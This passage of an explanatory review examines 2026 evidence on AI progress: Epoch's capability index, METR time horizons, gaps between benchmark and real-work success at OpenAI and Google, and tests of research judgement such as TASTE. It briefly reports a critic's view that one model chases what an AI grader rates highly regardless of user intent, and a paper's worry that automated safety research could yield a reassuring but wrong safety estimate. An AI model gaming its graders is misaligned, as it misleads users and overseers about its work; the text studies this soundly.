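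Epoch found strong evidence of acceleration in the Epoch index, the time horizons and the mathematics index. Across these three measures, fitting one line to reasoning models and another to all other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. Several curves in which progress keeps speeding up also predicted individual measures well, so Epoch could not determine an exact rate of growth.

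It also could not isolate the cause, because within the same few months companies began training models to write out their reasoning, used more reinforcement learning, and spent more computing power on running the models. "Reasoning models" is shorthand for all of these changes.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its results best. Epoch suggests this may be because WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. The WeirdML data also covers only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change. Progress on WeirdML was steady but still fast, with a doubling time of 4.8 months.

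Epoch warns that the three measures that accelerated are concentrated in programming and mathematics. AI companies have targeted these fields, where checkable answers suit reinforcement learning. Epoch's general index also shares some mathematics benchmarks with the mathematics index, so the agreement among the three measures is weaker evidence than three independent results would be. The measures also provide little evidence about work that only an expert can grade.

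### The indices in autumn 2026

In an update with data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the best non-reasoning models between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. When the first reasoning models appeared, their trend line was already almost 5 points above the other one, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the old pace.

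In Epoch's data, progress sped up in 2024 and then followed a straight line, with no further acceleration by the summer of 2026. Progress even seemed slow that summer. Of the models in the data, none released between mid-June and mid-August beat the 162.5 points that Claude Fable 5 had scored on 9 June, so by 13 August the record was 2 points below the trend.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, beating GPT-6 Astra's record of 169. They noted that Fable 5.2 was above the trend for reasoning models and that AI's contribution to AI research could be speeding up progress, but called the score "just one data point".

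Epoch's September trend line gives 168 for the week of Fable 5.2's release, with a 90% prediction range from about 164 to 174. The model was about five months ahead of the trend, at the upper edge of that range. A record near the top of the range should occur occasionally even if the underlying pace stays the same. Several more models that far above the old line would be much stronger evidence of a second acceleration.

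Scores also change after publication. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra 166 points, but by November its score was 169. That increase is half of Fable 5.2's lead over the trend. By November, Epoch had also adopted a new statistical method, introduced in Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (2026), to give better-justified ranges and compare models directly. For example, Epoch can now estimate a 72% probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. The new method changed the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average, so most of Astra's increase probably came from something else, such as new test results.

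Artificial Analysis publishes the other widely used index, the Intelligence Index, but its headline score is unsuitable for measuring acceleration. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the index as a weighted average of nine tests, in which knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each get a quarter of the weight. This average counts a rise from 50% to 55% the same as one from 90% to 95%, although the second is a gain in ability almost four times as large on the logistic scale with a discrimination of 1.

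The company also replaces the tests. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5 first with 63 points on version 4.1.1. On 17 November, its successor, Opus 5.5, had 59 points on version 5, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Because the tests had changed, the lower score doesn't show that Anthropic's models got worse. Within version 5, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points more than GPT-6 Astra and came second to Fable 5.2. For trends over time, Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* uses a separate Progress Index, which applies item response theory as Epoch does.

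### Whether "faster" has a fixed meaning

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that nobody has a scale that measures AI capability in equal units. Celsius has equal units, so a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as one from 20 to 30. A pupil who gets six questions right on a test is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four, but isn't 50% better. Without equal units, people can rank models but cannot say whether this year's improvement was larger than last year's.

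Whether progress appears to accelerate can depend on the scale used to measure it. If a score goes from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8 over three years, the yearly gains grow. The base-2 logarithm of that score goes from 0 to 1 to 2 to 3, so its yearly gains are constant. The models rank in the same order on both scales.

Lewis thinks METR's time horizons and Epoch's index show essentially the same progress on different scales, even though METR's curve is steeper. Solving another 6% of METR's tasks corresponds to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so constant gains in the number of tasks solved appear as exponential growth in hours.

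Treating time horizons as units of capability also produces odd results. Lewis cites horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. On that scale, this one update was a larger advance than all the progress in computing up to Opus 4.5. METR doesn't claim that time horizons measure capability this way, but people who cite its chart as proof that AI in general is improving exponentially assume something close to it.

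Item response theory can't supply equal units either, because its units depend on the choice of the logistic function. The paper behind Epoch's index tried replacing that function with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and the two fitted the data almost equally well, explaining 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation in scores respectively. Lewis concedes that the choice of function changes small details more than the overall trend.

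Lewis is more concerned that the benchmarks changed at the same time as the models. From 2024, researchers released many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. He calculates that these benchmarks have about 1.5 times the discrimination of older ones. If the mix of tests moved towards what new models do best, the index would favour those models, and some of the apparent acceleration would come from the change in tests.

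METR's task set could have a similar problem. Its easiest quarter is mostly very short software actions, while most of the rest are longer tasks that need many correct steps in a row. Because errors compound over many steps, the longer tasks should separate models more sharply. Lewis finds that progress appears to speed up around when models finish the short tasks and start on the long ones. If the task set does have this problem, the acceleration in time horizons would not independently confirm the one in Epoch's index, because both could come from the same measurement fault.

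WeirdML fits this account because it is a single benchmark with relatively low discrimination and showed no acceleration. But it also fits Epoch's explanation, and Lewis admits his evidence is far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may really separate models more sharply, in which case the index would already account for this. Older benchmarks may also seem less discriminating only because most of the models in the data are too strong for them.

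Some findings don't depend on the scale. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, on 24 February 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model, three days later. Epoch gives them 141.8 and 137.6 points, and their 90% ranges don't overlap. Stretching or squeezing the scale would change the size of the gap but could not put GPT-4.5 ahead. So across the benchmarks in the index, the best reasoning models did improve on what other models could do at the time. But the claim that they have since improved "more than twice as fast" depends on the scale.

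Evidence since August has mostly supported Lewis's narrower point that the numbers depend on modelling choices. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) gives one example. A logistic curve never reaches 100%, so a perfect score would imply infinite ability, and statisticians have to replace it with a slightly lower score. With a discrimination of 1, replacing it with 99% puts the model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above.

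Even the order of two models can depend on the mix of tests. Lee's breakdown puts GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, but behind it on software engineering, 164 to 167. An index with more programming benchmarks could have reversed the overall ranking. A high score can also be a poor guide to usefulness at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that neither of these models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, although they were the top two on Epoch's index.

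In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months on METR's new, harder tasks, so the evidence for a fast recent pace does not come only from the old tasks. This result cannot show whether progress sped up in 2024, because models from before then would fail nearly all of the new tasks. A better test would run models from 2023 to 2026 on one fixed set of questions, with enough easy, medium and hard ones for every model to get some right and some wrong. Epoch says the main limit on its own analysis is the shortage of benchmarks with such a wide range of difficulty.

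Lewis regards economic measures as the least bad alternative, because a change in unemployment or in what people will pay for a model matters in its own right. But those measures also depend on prices, competition and how quickly firms adopt AI. For forecasting, it is often better to ask when models will reach a particular level on a particular kind of work, because the answer is a date, which people can check without measuring capability in equal units.

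### Whether the faster pace will fade

Another objection is that progress did speed up in 2024 but will probably slow again, because companies can expand reinforcement learning quickly only while it takes up a small share of their computing power. This is the same argument made earlier about METR's time horizons.

Suppose a company uses 1% of its computing power for reinforcement learning and increases that amount tenfold a year, while its total computing power grows 2.5-fold. Reinforcement learning's share would rise to 4% after one year, 16% after two and 64% after three, and would reach 100% a few months later. From then on, the computing power used for it could grow only 2.5-fold a year. If every tenfold increase brings the same gain in ability, the yearly gain from reinforcement learning would fall by about 60%.

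The figure of 2.5 is close to what Bogaart and colleagues report for the world's AI computing capacity. The amount added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. A single company can grow faster than this by taking a larger share of the new chips, but the industry as a whole cannot.

Letting models reason for longer has a similar limit, since each answer then costs more. But the autumn's results suggest that some recent gains did not depend on spending more per answer. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol matched the score of the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. Some of that saving may reflect lower prices rather than less computing power, but it is very large for models released so close together.

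Under this argument, the slowdown could arrive as late as 2027, so data up to early December 2026 cannot refute it. The data do count against the version in which progress should already have slowed. METR's doubling time in November was still about half the original seven months, and Fable 5.2 beat Epoch's trend. But we would also expect these results if another source of progress, such as AI's help with research, had begun to replace the gains from expanding reinforcement learning, and neither measure can distinguish that from continued gains from reinforcement learning.

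A slowdown would not undo the gains models have already made. Time horizons that double every 3.6 months grow about 100-fold in two years, compared with 11-fold if they double every seven months. If the doubling time then returned to seven months, models would stay almost two years ahead of where they would have been had it never changed.

A slowdown would also take time to notice. If Epoch's index followed its September trend to the end of 2026, it would stand at about 170. Another year at 14 points would take it to 184, while a return to 6 points a year would take it to 176. After six months the two paths would be 4 points apart, about as far as Epoch's 90% range extends below its trend line, so a single disappointing model in spring 2027 would not be enough to show that the faster pace had ended.

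## Whether benchmark gains carry over to real work

Unlike most paid work, benchmark tasks usually come with everything an agent needs to do them. Suppose a manager asks an engineer to make the company's invoices load faster. The engineer has to ask around to learn that the accounts department copies data out of the same files every Friday, or that a colleague is halfway through rewriting the code that produces them. The manager may realise only after seeing the result that customers wanted shorter invoices. And the new code may be so tangled that the next person to change it breaks something. An automatic test of loading speed would catch none of these problems.

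Agents should therefore succeed less often at work than on benchmarks, but benchmark gains can still carry over. If agents always succeeded half as often at work, a model that went from 40% to 80% on a benchmark would go from 20% to 40% at work, so both rates would double. Success at work would grow proportionally more slowly only if the ratio of work success to benchmark success fell as scores rose. There is much better evidence about the size of that ratio than about whether it is falling.

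### Code that passes its tests but fails review

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares two ways of scoring AI agents' code: manual review and the project's own tests. Agents from early 2025 attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. They often wrote working code that nobody could easily use as it stood, because it had too few tests, poor formatting or low general quality. Careless prompting is an unlikely explanation, since METR had spent a few hours refining the agent's instructions. For one randomly chosen attempt per task, METR judged by hand whether the project could accept the code without substantial extra work, and compared that judgment with the test results.

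In a larger comparison in March 2026, METR (2026) asked four active maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 AI-written pull requests as if deciding whether to accept them. The maintainers came from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that gives agents reported problems from real projects and runs tests on their fixes. According to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark's automatic score. They objected to poor code and to changes that broke something elsewhere. Some fixes that had passed the tests didn't do their main job.

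Maintainers also reject some good human work, so METR had them review human-written fixes to the same problems. If a maintainer accepts 80% of the human fixes and 32% of the AI ones, the AI's adjusted acceptance rate is 32/80, or 40%. Agents' adjusted rates were about half their benchmark scores, so an agent that scored 60% on the benchmark would have an adjusted rate of roughly 30%.

That is a large reduction, but it probably overstates how much of the work is wasted. A patch that needs 20 minutes of tidying can still save someone an afternoon. People also usually revise their patches when maintainers ask for changes, and an agent could often do the same.

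METR also found signs that code quality, as judged by maintainers, was improving more slowly than benchmark scores. This would matter more for judging the pace of progress, but METR had weaker evidence for it. Newer benchmarks such as FrontierCode 2.0 are designed to avoid this problem by grading whether a maintainer would accept the change.

### Timing developers with and without AI

METR ran a randomised trial, published in July 2025, to measure directly whether AI saves developers time, which reviewing an agent's code can't show. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for years, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. If the developers had chosen for themselves, they would have used AI where they expected it to help most, and the tasks done with AI would have been different in kind from those done without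 it.

The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They had actually taken 19% longer than they would have without AI.

METR (2026) collected the data between February and June 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Even in 2025, it applied to people who knew their large projects well, and so had the least to gain from an assistant that didn't. The more lasting finding is that skilled people thought AI sped up their work when it slowed them down, and their estimates were off by a wide margin.

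METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers, but many developers had come to depend on AI and wouldn't join a study in which they might have to work without it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that some who did join left out of the study the tasks they expected AI to speed up.

A study can understate how much time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI would cut the total from 20 hours to 15, a saving of 25%. If the developer keeps four of the five faster tasks out of the study, AI cuts the time for the remaining six from 12 hours to 11, a saving of only 8%.

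Timing each task also became misleading once developers started running several agents in parallel. Two tasks might each take two hours by hand and three hours with an agent. Each task then takes 50% longer with AI, but a developer who runs both agents at the same time finishes both tasks in three hours instead of four.

The raw results, an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, are therefore probably too low, though nobody knows by how much. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, warned against posts that presented the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity gain, because METR considered the data too compromised to give a reliable figure. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but called its data "only very weak evidence for the size of this increase" (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually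 slower*).

Because the trial was no longer workable, METR surveyed people instead. In the May survey, the typical respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times (METR, 2026). Both answers can be true, since someone who uses AI to produce ten extra charts may have worked much faster without adding much value if those charts weren't worth making by hand.

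Looking back, respondents also thought that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR was running its first trial that month, and the developers in it were slower with AI. This is a reason to suspect that the survey's figures are too high, although the two results don't contradict each other, because the groups did different work and answered different questions. METR's own staff, who know the earlier result best, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Respondents said AI made their work 2 times as valuable in March 2026 and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. If people exaggerate by a similar proportion each year, those answers are better evidence that AI's help is growing than of how large it is.

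Merged code is a more objective record than memory. Epoch AI examined OpenAI's public repository for Codex and had three frontier models estimate how long one experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each change. By these estimates, a contributor's output would have taken more than 24 hours to reproduce on a small but growing share of active days. The project had accepted all of this code, so the objection about unusable patches has less force here. But the hours are AI models' estimates, and the contributors build the tool they are using, which makes them about the most favourable group to study.

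### Delegated research tasks at OpenAI and Google

AI companies can see how often agents complete the tasks that employees give them in their daily work, but outsiders can't. OpenAI published such figures on 18 November 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

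Success also varied with the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded 79% of the time when asked to watch training runs for problems, and 25% of the time when asked to write the code that runs finished models for users.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) explains how the company counted successes in its earlier figures. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would take a person and looked for evidence of how the task turned out. OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If agents succeeded at 40 out of 100 tasks, failed at 47, and had unclear results on 13, the published success rate would be 40 out of 87, or 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 53%. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so readers can't simply combine the two sets of figures.

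In the six months before the September report, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the tasks of four to eight hours that agents completed successfully. According to the same report, OpenAI had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim is consistent with the intervention data only because OpenAI defines the intern as working under human direction.

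The rise since March is harder to interpret than the level, because researchers choose what to delegate. As they learn what agents are good at, they can delegate more of that work and less of the rest, which would raise the success rate even if the agents didn't improve. For example, if 10% of delegated tasks were monitoring training runs and 90% were serving code, the figures above would give an overall success rate of about 30%. If the split were 40% and 60%, the rate would be 47%. OpenAI reported in September that agents were doing notably more monitoring by August than in January.

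The bias could also go the other way. A researcher who starts to trust agents may give them vaguer and harder tasks, and the same report says researchers were delegating longer and more high-level work. Sorting tasks by length removes some of this effect, but a three-hour task can be routine or very hard. OpenAI cautions that its figures don't isolate changes in capability. It could isolate them by saving a sample of the tasks researchers delegated in March, with the associated files, and running each new model on them.

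A success rate also leaves out work that nobody can hand over as a task. Narayanan expects AI to take on anything that people understand well enough to specify, while people do the work between those tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. He points to programming, where AI now writes nearly all the code for many teams. Those teams release software moderately faster, but he thinks it is unclear whether their users are better off. If he is right, agents could succeed at every task they receive and still be unable to do the whole job.

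Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) similarly finds that AI is automating some parts of AI research and development but that people remain involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the model or contribute. That figure can't be compared with OpenAI's success rates because it measures how often people took part, and they may do so out of caution or habit when the model could have managed alone.

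### Naam's comparison with the benchmark trend

In an essay of 21 November, the writer Ramez Naam used the two companies' figures to argue that forecasters have badly overestimated what AI can do at work. He put the 80% time horizon for real work at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times longer. The schedule in *AI 2027* would require horizons more than 110 times longer than his.

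Applying METR's curve to figures like OpenAI's gives 80% success on tasks of roughly 16 minutes. Success falls from 46% in the two-to-four-hour band to 35% in the next. The midpoints of these bands, counting in doublings, are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, one doubling apart. The natural logarithm of the odds falls from −0.16 to −0.62 between them, so the slope, β, is 0.46 per doubling of task length. On that slope, success reaches 50% at 2.2 hours. The log odds of 80% success are 1.39, about three times the slope, so reaching 80% means halving 2.2 hours three times, to roughly 16 minutes.

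The benchmark side of the comparison comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index. Models with both an index score and a METR time horizon show how much the horizon tends to lengthen as the score rises, and Naam uses that relationship to predict a horizon from a score. For the ratios of 33 and 41, he bases the prediction on the company's own model, so he compares OpenAI's models at work with OpenAI's models on benchmarks.

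He also says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend. Applying the same two-point calculation to March as well supports his claim for the 80% horizon, but not for the 50% horizon.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
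| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is slower than METR's 3.6 months but still fast. The 80% horizon hardly moved, because agents improved most on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length. METR had warned that its own 80% horizons could behave this way. The gap between METR's horizons and those implied by OpenAI's figures also depends on the success rate chosen. At 50%, METR's longest horizon for a public model is 27 hours, about 12 times the 2.2 hours implied by OpenAI's figures, compared with Naam's 33 times at 80%.

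These implied horizons depend on extending a line through only two points from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes, and such a long extrapolation can be badly wrong. Directly counting how often agents finish 15-minute tasks would give much better evidence. The selection problem applies here too, since a change in what researchers delegate would change both horizons.

After publishing, Naam replied to three criticisms, one of which is that the Epoch index may not be the best measure. Predicting horizons from it is risky for the strongest models, because until November METR had too few long tasks to measure them reliably. This most affects his largest ratios, which compare each company's work with the best model available on 1 September. He credits that model with a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's and 177 times Google's. For a fair comparison, the 26.7 hours must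 be an 80% horizon, but when METR tested public models on its new tasks in November, it found a 50% horizon of at most 27 hours. The ratios are also sensitive to small changes in the shorter horizon. The ratio of 133 implies 12 minutes for OpenAI, and 16 minutes would lower it to 100.

The ratio of 33 is more reliable, because most of the gap remains when METR's own measurements replace the predictions from the index. With a slope of 0.7, METR's measured 50% horizon of 27 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of almost seven hours, still about 25 times OpenAI's 16 minutes.

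The criticism about impossible tasks is more serious. METR removes faulty tasks from its test set, but researchers at work regularly ask for things that nobody could deliver, such as a fix for a fault in another team's system or a result that the data doesn't contain. If 15% of delegated tasks are impossible, agents that complete 46% of all tasks are completing 54% of the possible ones, and the 80% horizon for possible tasks alone is 34 minutes instead of 16. If 30% are impossible, the horizon rises to 78 minutes, and the ratio falls from 33 to about 7.

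Nobody outside OpenAI knows what share of the tasks are impossible or too badly described for anyone to do, but the company could estimate it from very short tasks. If agents' success levels off at, say, 85% even on tasks of a few minutes, most of the remaining 15% are probably of this kind.

METR and OpenAI also measure human time differently. METR times skilled people who are new to a project. OpenAI's classifier estimates how long a task would take a person, and if its estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, an hour on its scale represents more work than an hour on METR's. If a newcomer needed three times as long, 16 minutes of that researcher's time would correspond to 48 minutes on METR's scale, and the ratio would fall to 11. Together with a modest share of impossible tasks, this difference could explain most of the gap, even if AI had no particular weakness on real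 work.

OpenAI also counts a task as unaided only if nobody intervened. A researcher at the screen may give a one-line instruction and correct the agent as it goes, because that is quicker than writing full instructions in advance. METR's agents, by contrast, get full instructions. Agents given a better brief would probably have completed some of the tasks OpenAI doesn't count unaided, but writing that brief is part of the work, and a benchmark doesn't measure that part.

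The remaining criticism is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies in the comparison. Such a lead can't explain the ratio of 33, which compares OpenAI's models with their own benchmark results, but it could mean that Naam's conclusion doesn't apply to Anthropic. However, Anthropic would need a lead of five doublings, or about 18 months at METR's latest pace, for its agents to have an 80% horizon of nine hours at work while OpenAI's had 16 minutes. Its public lead in November was five points on Epoch's index, or about four months of progress.

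Anthropic's internal models may be further ahead than its public ones, but its published data isn't enough to tell. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains that Anthropic reports the share of its research and development work that Claude leads, meaning it does most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Calculating a time horizon instead requires Claude's success rate on tasks of each length. Naam calls on Anthropic to publish data as detailed as OpenAI's.

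## Whether models can exercise judgement

Some of the tasks that OpenAI's agents failed may have been impossible or badly described. Noticing this before spending hours on a task is part of what people mean by judgement. Shumer's impression of good judgement can't replace a repeatable test. Judgement is too broad to test as a whole, but it includes at least four narrower abilities that experimenters can test separately.

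| Ability | A possible test | A shortcut the test must catch |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a worthwhile problem | Experts compare AI and human proposals without knowing who wrote them | Proposing whatever is fashionable |
| Telling good work from bad without a quick check | The model rates work that experts have already rated | Preferring long or confident writing |
| Noticing that an instruction is mistaken | Some briefs contain a deliberate mistake | Objecting to every brief |
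| Knowing when to stop or ask | Some briefs leave out an important decision | Asking about everything |

The shortcuts matter because a model that objects to everything will catch every mistake. Suppose one brief in ten is mistaken, and a model objects to 90% of the mistaken briefs and 40% of the sound ones. In 100 briefs it will make 9 justified objections and 36 unjustified ones, and its user will soon stop reading its objections.

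Asking also takes the user's time. If a question takes five minutes and a wrong guess wastes two hours, an agent should ask whenever its chance of guessing wrong is above 5/120, or about 4%. If a wrong guess wastes only ten minutes, the agent should ask only when it is more likely to be wrong than right. A test could check whether an agent asks more often when a wrong guess would waste more time.

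The best measurements so far are of how well models choose problems and assess work. Evidence on the other two abilities is mostly scattered observations. In June, METR saw Claude Mythos 5 occasionally misread nuanced instructions in difficult software tasks. On a more open-ended research task, the model also made poor choices about which measures of success to use and which information to prioritise.

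Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. He had thought "those days were behind us". OpenAI also made the model that impressed Shumer, so if Mowshowitz is right, a developer's later models can be worse at this even as they get better at hard problems. But his account is also an impression, and he says some users like the model.

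### METR's judgement tasks

METR's November update includes a few tasks that call for judgement about AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations for METR, and METR's staff scored the designs. The staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Yet METR described the performance of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

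Both findings can be true if a design can meet the bar without being useful, for example because it is clear and workable but measures something METR already knows or nobody needs to know. The change over the year is real progress, but two verbal grades are too little evidence to tell how fast models are improving or when their designs will become useful. Researchers also discard plenty of their own ideas, so it would help to know how many designs by people the same staff would use.

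In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had already used a test of this kind, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), to evaluate Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) and Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues describe how they built the test in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026). Each item pairs a text defending a position, for example in ethics or decision theory, with a critique of it. Experts rate how central the critique's target is to the position, how successfully the critique attacks it, how correct and clear the critique is, and how much of it is irrelevant. They also give the critique an overall score. A critique could be entirely correct but get a low score because it attacks a minor point.

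Ratings of arguments allow researchers to measure judgement on questions that have no agreed answer, since experts who disagree about a conclusion may still agree that an argument for it is bad. By Epoch AI's count, the dataset has 1,461 arguments and 2,140 expert ratings. A model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts'. A correlation of 1 means the model's ratings rise and fall exactly in line with theirs, and 0 means the two are unrelated.

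The writer Benjamin Todd argues in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* (2026) that people who treat such gaps as evidence of slow progress confuse being worse at something with not improving quickly. LMCA scores have risen steadily for three years, and if the trend since 2023 continues, models will match human experts in the first half of 2028. His distinction is correct, and it weakens any argument that relies only on models' present shortcomings. The date is less certain because it comes from extending one trend by more than a year. Matching the experts would also show only that a model can assess arguments as they do, and it might still be unable to think of a good argument itself.

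METR has too few judgement tasks to make such a forecast from its own results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) quotes METR's Matt Putz as saying that these tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". An experiment on research proposals shows why they are hard to study.

### TASTE

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals, then recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5 on their own, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

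Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions to find out why. In 23% of disagreements, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. In another 21% they weighted importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and in 17% one of them had misread the proposal.

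To get a usable answer key, Baig and colleagues kept a preference only if a researcher held it with strong confidence after the discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs. The team estimates that other researchers would agree with the key 77% of the time, so that figure describes human performance on fairly clear cases.

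The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the key 60% of the time. The other 18 models scored within the range expected from guessing. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so even Fable 5's result could be luck. If all 19 models guessed at random, there would be roughly a 40% chance that at least one scored 60%. However, Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned more, and it improved by the same amount when it rated proposals one at a time. This is some evidence that it was doing more than guessing.

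No model should be expected to score 100%, because the key must contain mistakes. Suppose each pair has a better proposal, and two equally reliable researchers each pick it with probability q, making their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.77,

which gives a q of about 0.87. A model that always picked the better proposal would score about 87%. On the same assumptions, Fable 5's 60% means that it picked the better proposal about 64% of the time.

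Part of Fable 5's shortfall seems to come from an error specific enough that training could probably correct it. Opus 4.6 had written each proposal in response to a question, and the researchers' instructions were not to focus on how well a proposal answered it. Models saw the same instructions but still gave the question too much weight, which mattered most when both proposals answered the same one. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it got only about 4 of the other 18 pairs right, compared with the 9 expected from guessing. Hiding the question raised models' scores on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

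In a discussion of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, a reader pointed out that the researchers, unlike the models, had talked over their scores. One of the creators agreed that it might be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had conferred. Another reader calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. Perhaps both people and models would do better with more time.

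Scoring models by researchers' preferences has a deeper limitation. If a model were better than the researchers at predicting which projects would succeed, it would still lose marks whenever it was right and they were wrong. One alternative is to score models by what happens later. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* describes TastyBench, which ranks papers by how quickly other papers begin to cite them. This method doesn't need experts, but a paper can also attract citations because its topic is fashionable or its authors are famous.

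Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on TASTE, although both were among the leaders on general benchmarks for agents. This is the clearest sign so far that general progress doesn't automatically improve research judgement, but it isn't conclusive, because 92 pairs are too few to reveal a modest improvement. Some of the low scores were also caused by sensitivity to the order of the proposals. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, some models changed the probability they gave each one by up to 25 percentage points, and the models that changed most tended to score lowest.

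### Why training helps less directly

Scores for judgement are slow to collect. Judging by the schedule that Baig and colleagues describe, the researchers spent about 90 hours producing 92 usable comparisons, or roughly an hour on each. Reinforcement learning needs far more scores than anyone could collect at that rate. Waiting for real results would take even longer, since a research project can last months.

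A company can instead train one model to imitate the experts and use it to score another. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* gives evidence that simple fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, can draw out models' ability to assess conceptual arguments, and suggests using the same method to build automatic graders. However, a model trained against such a grader may learn to produce whatever the grader overrates. Mowshowitz sees something like this in Astra, which he finds very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it.

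Using many AI graders would help less than it might seem to, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If each grader's error has variance v, and the errors of any two graders have a correlation of r, the average of n graders has an error variance of

v × [r + (1 − r)/n].

If graders' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging two graders reduces the variance by 25%, but averaging a thousand reduces it by only about 50%. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues make a similar argument about automated safety research in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They worry that a company could combine many AI-produced results into one reassuring but badly wrong estimate of a new model's safety, even if no AI tried to deceive anyone. A post about the paper, with the same title, acknowledges that human researchers share systematic biases too.

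Training on checkable work may still improve judgement indirectly. Todd argues that verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods also work on less checkable tasks, but more slowly. He also argues that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others, though he accepts that research taste and conceptual reasoning may be improving more slowly than average. The TASTE creator who replied on LessWrong was more cautious, reasoning that models would probably be much stronger already if training for one hard-to-check benchmark brought large gains on others. The near-chance scores of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol support the more cautious view, at least for this kind of judgement.

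### Success by trial and feedback

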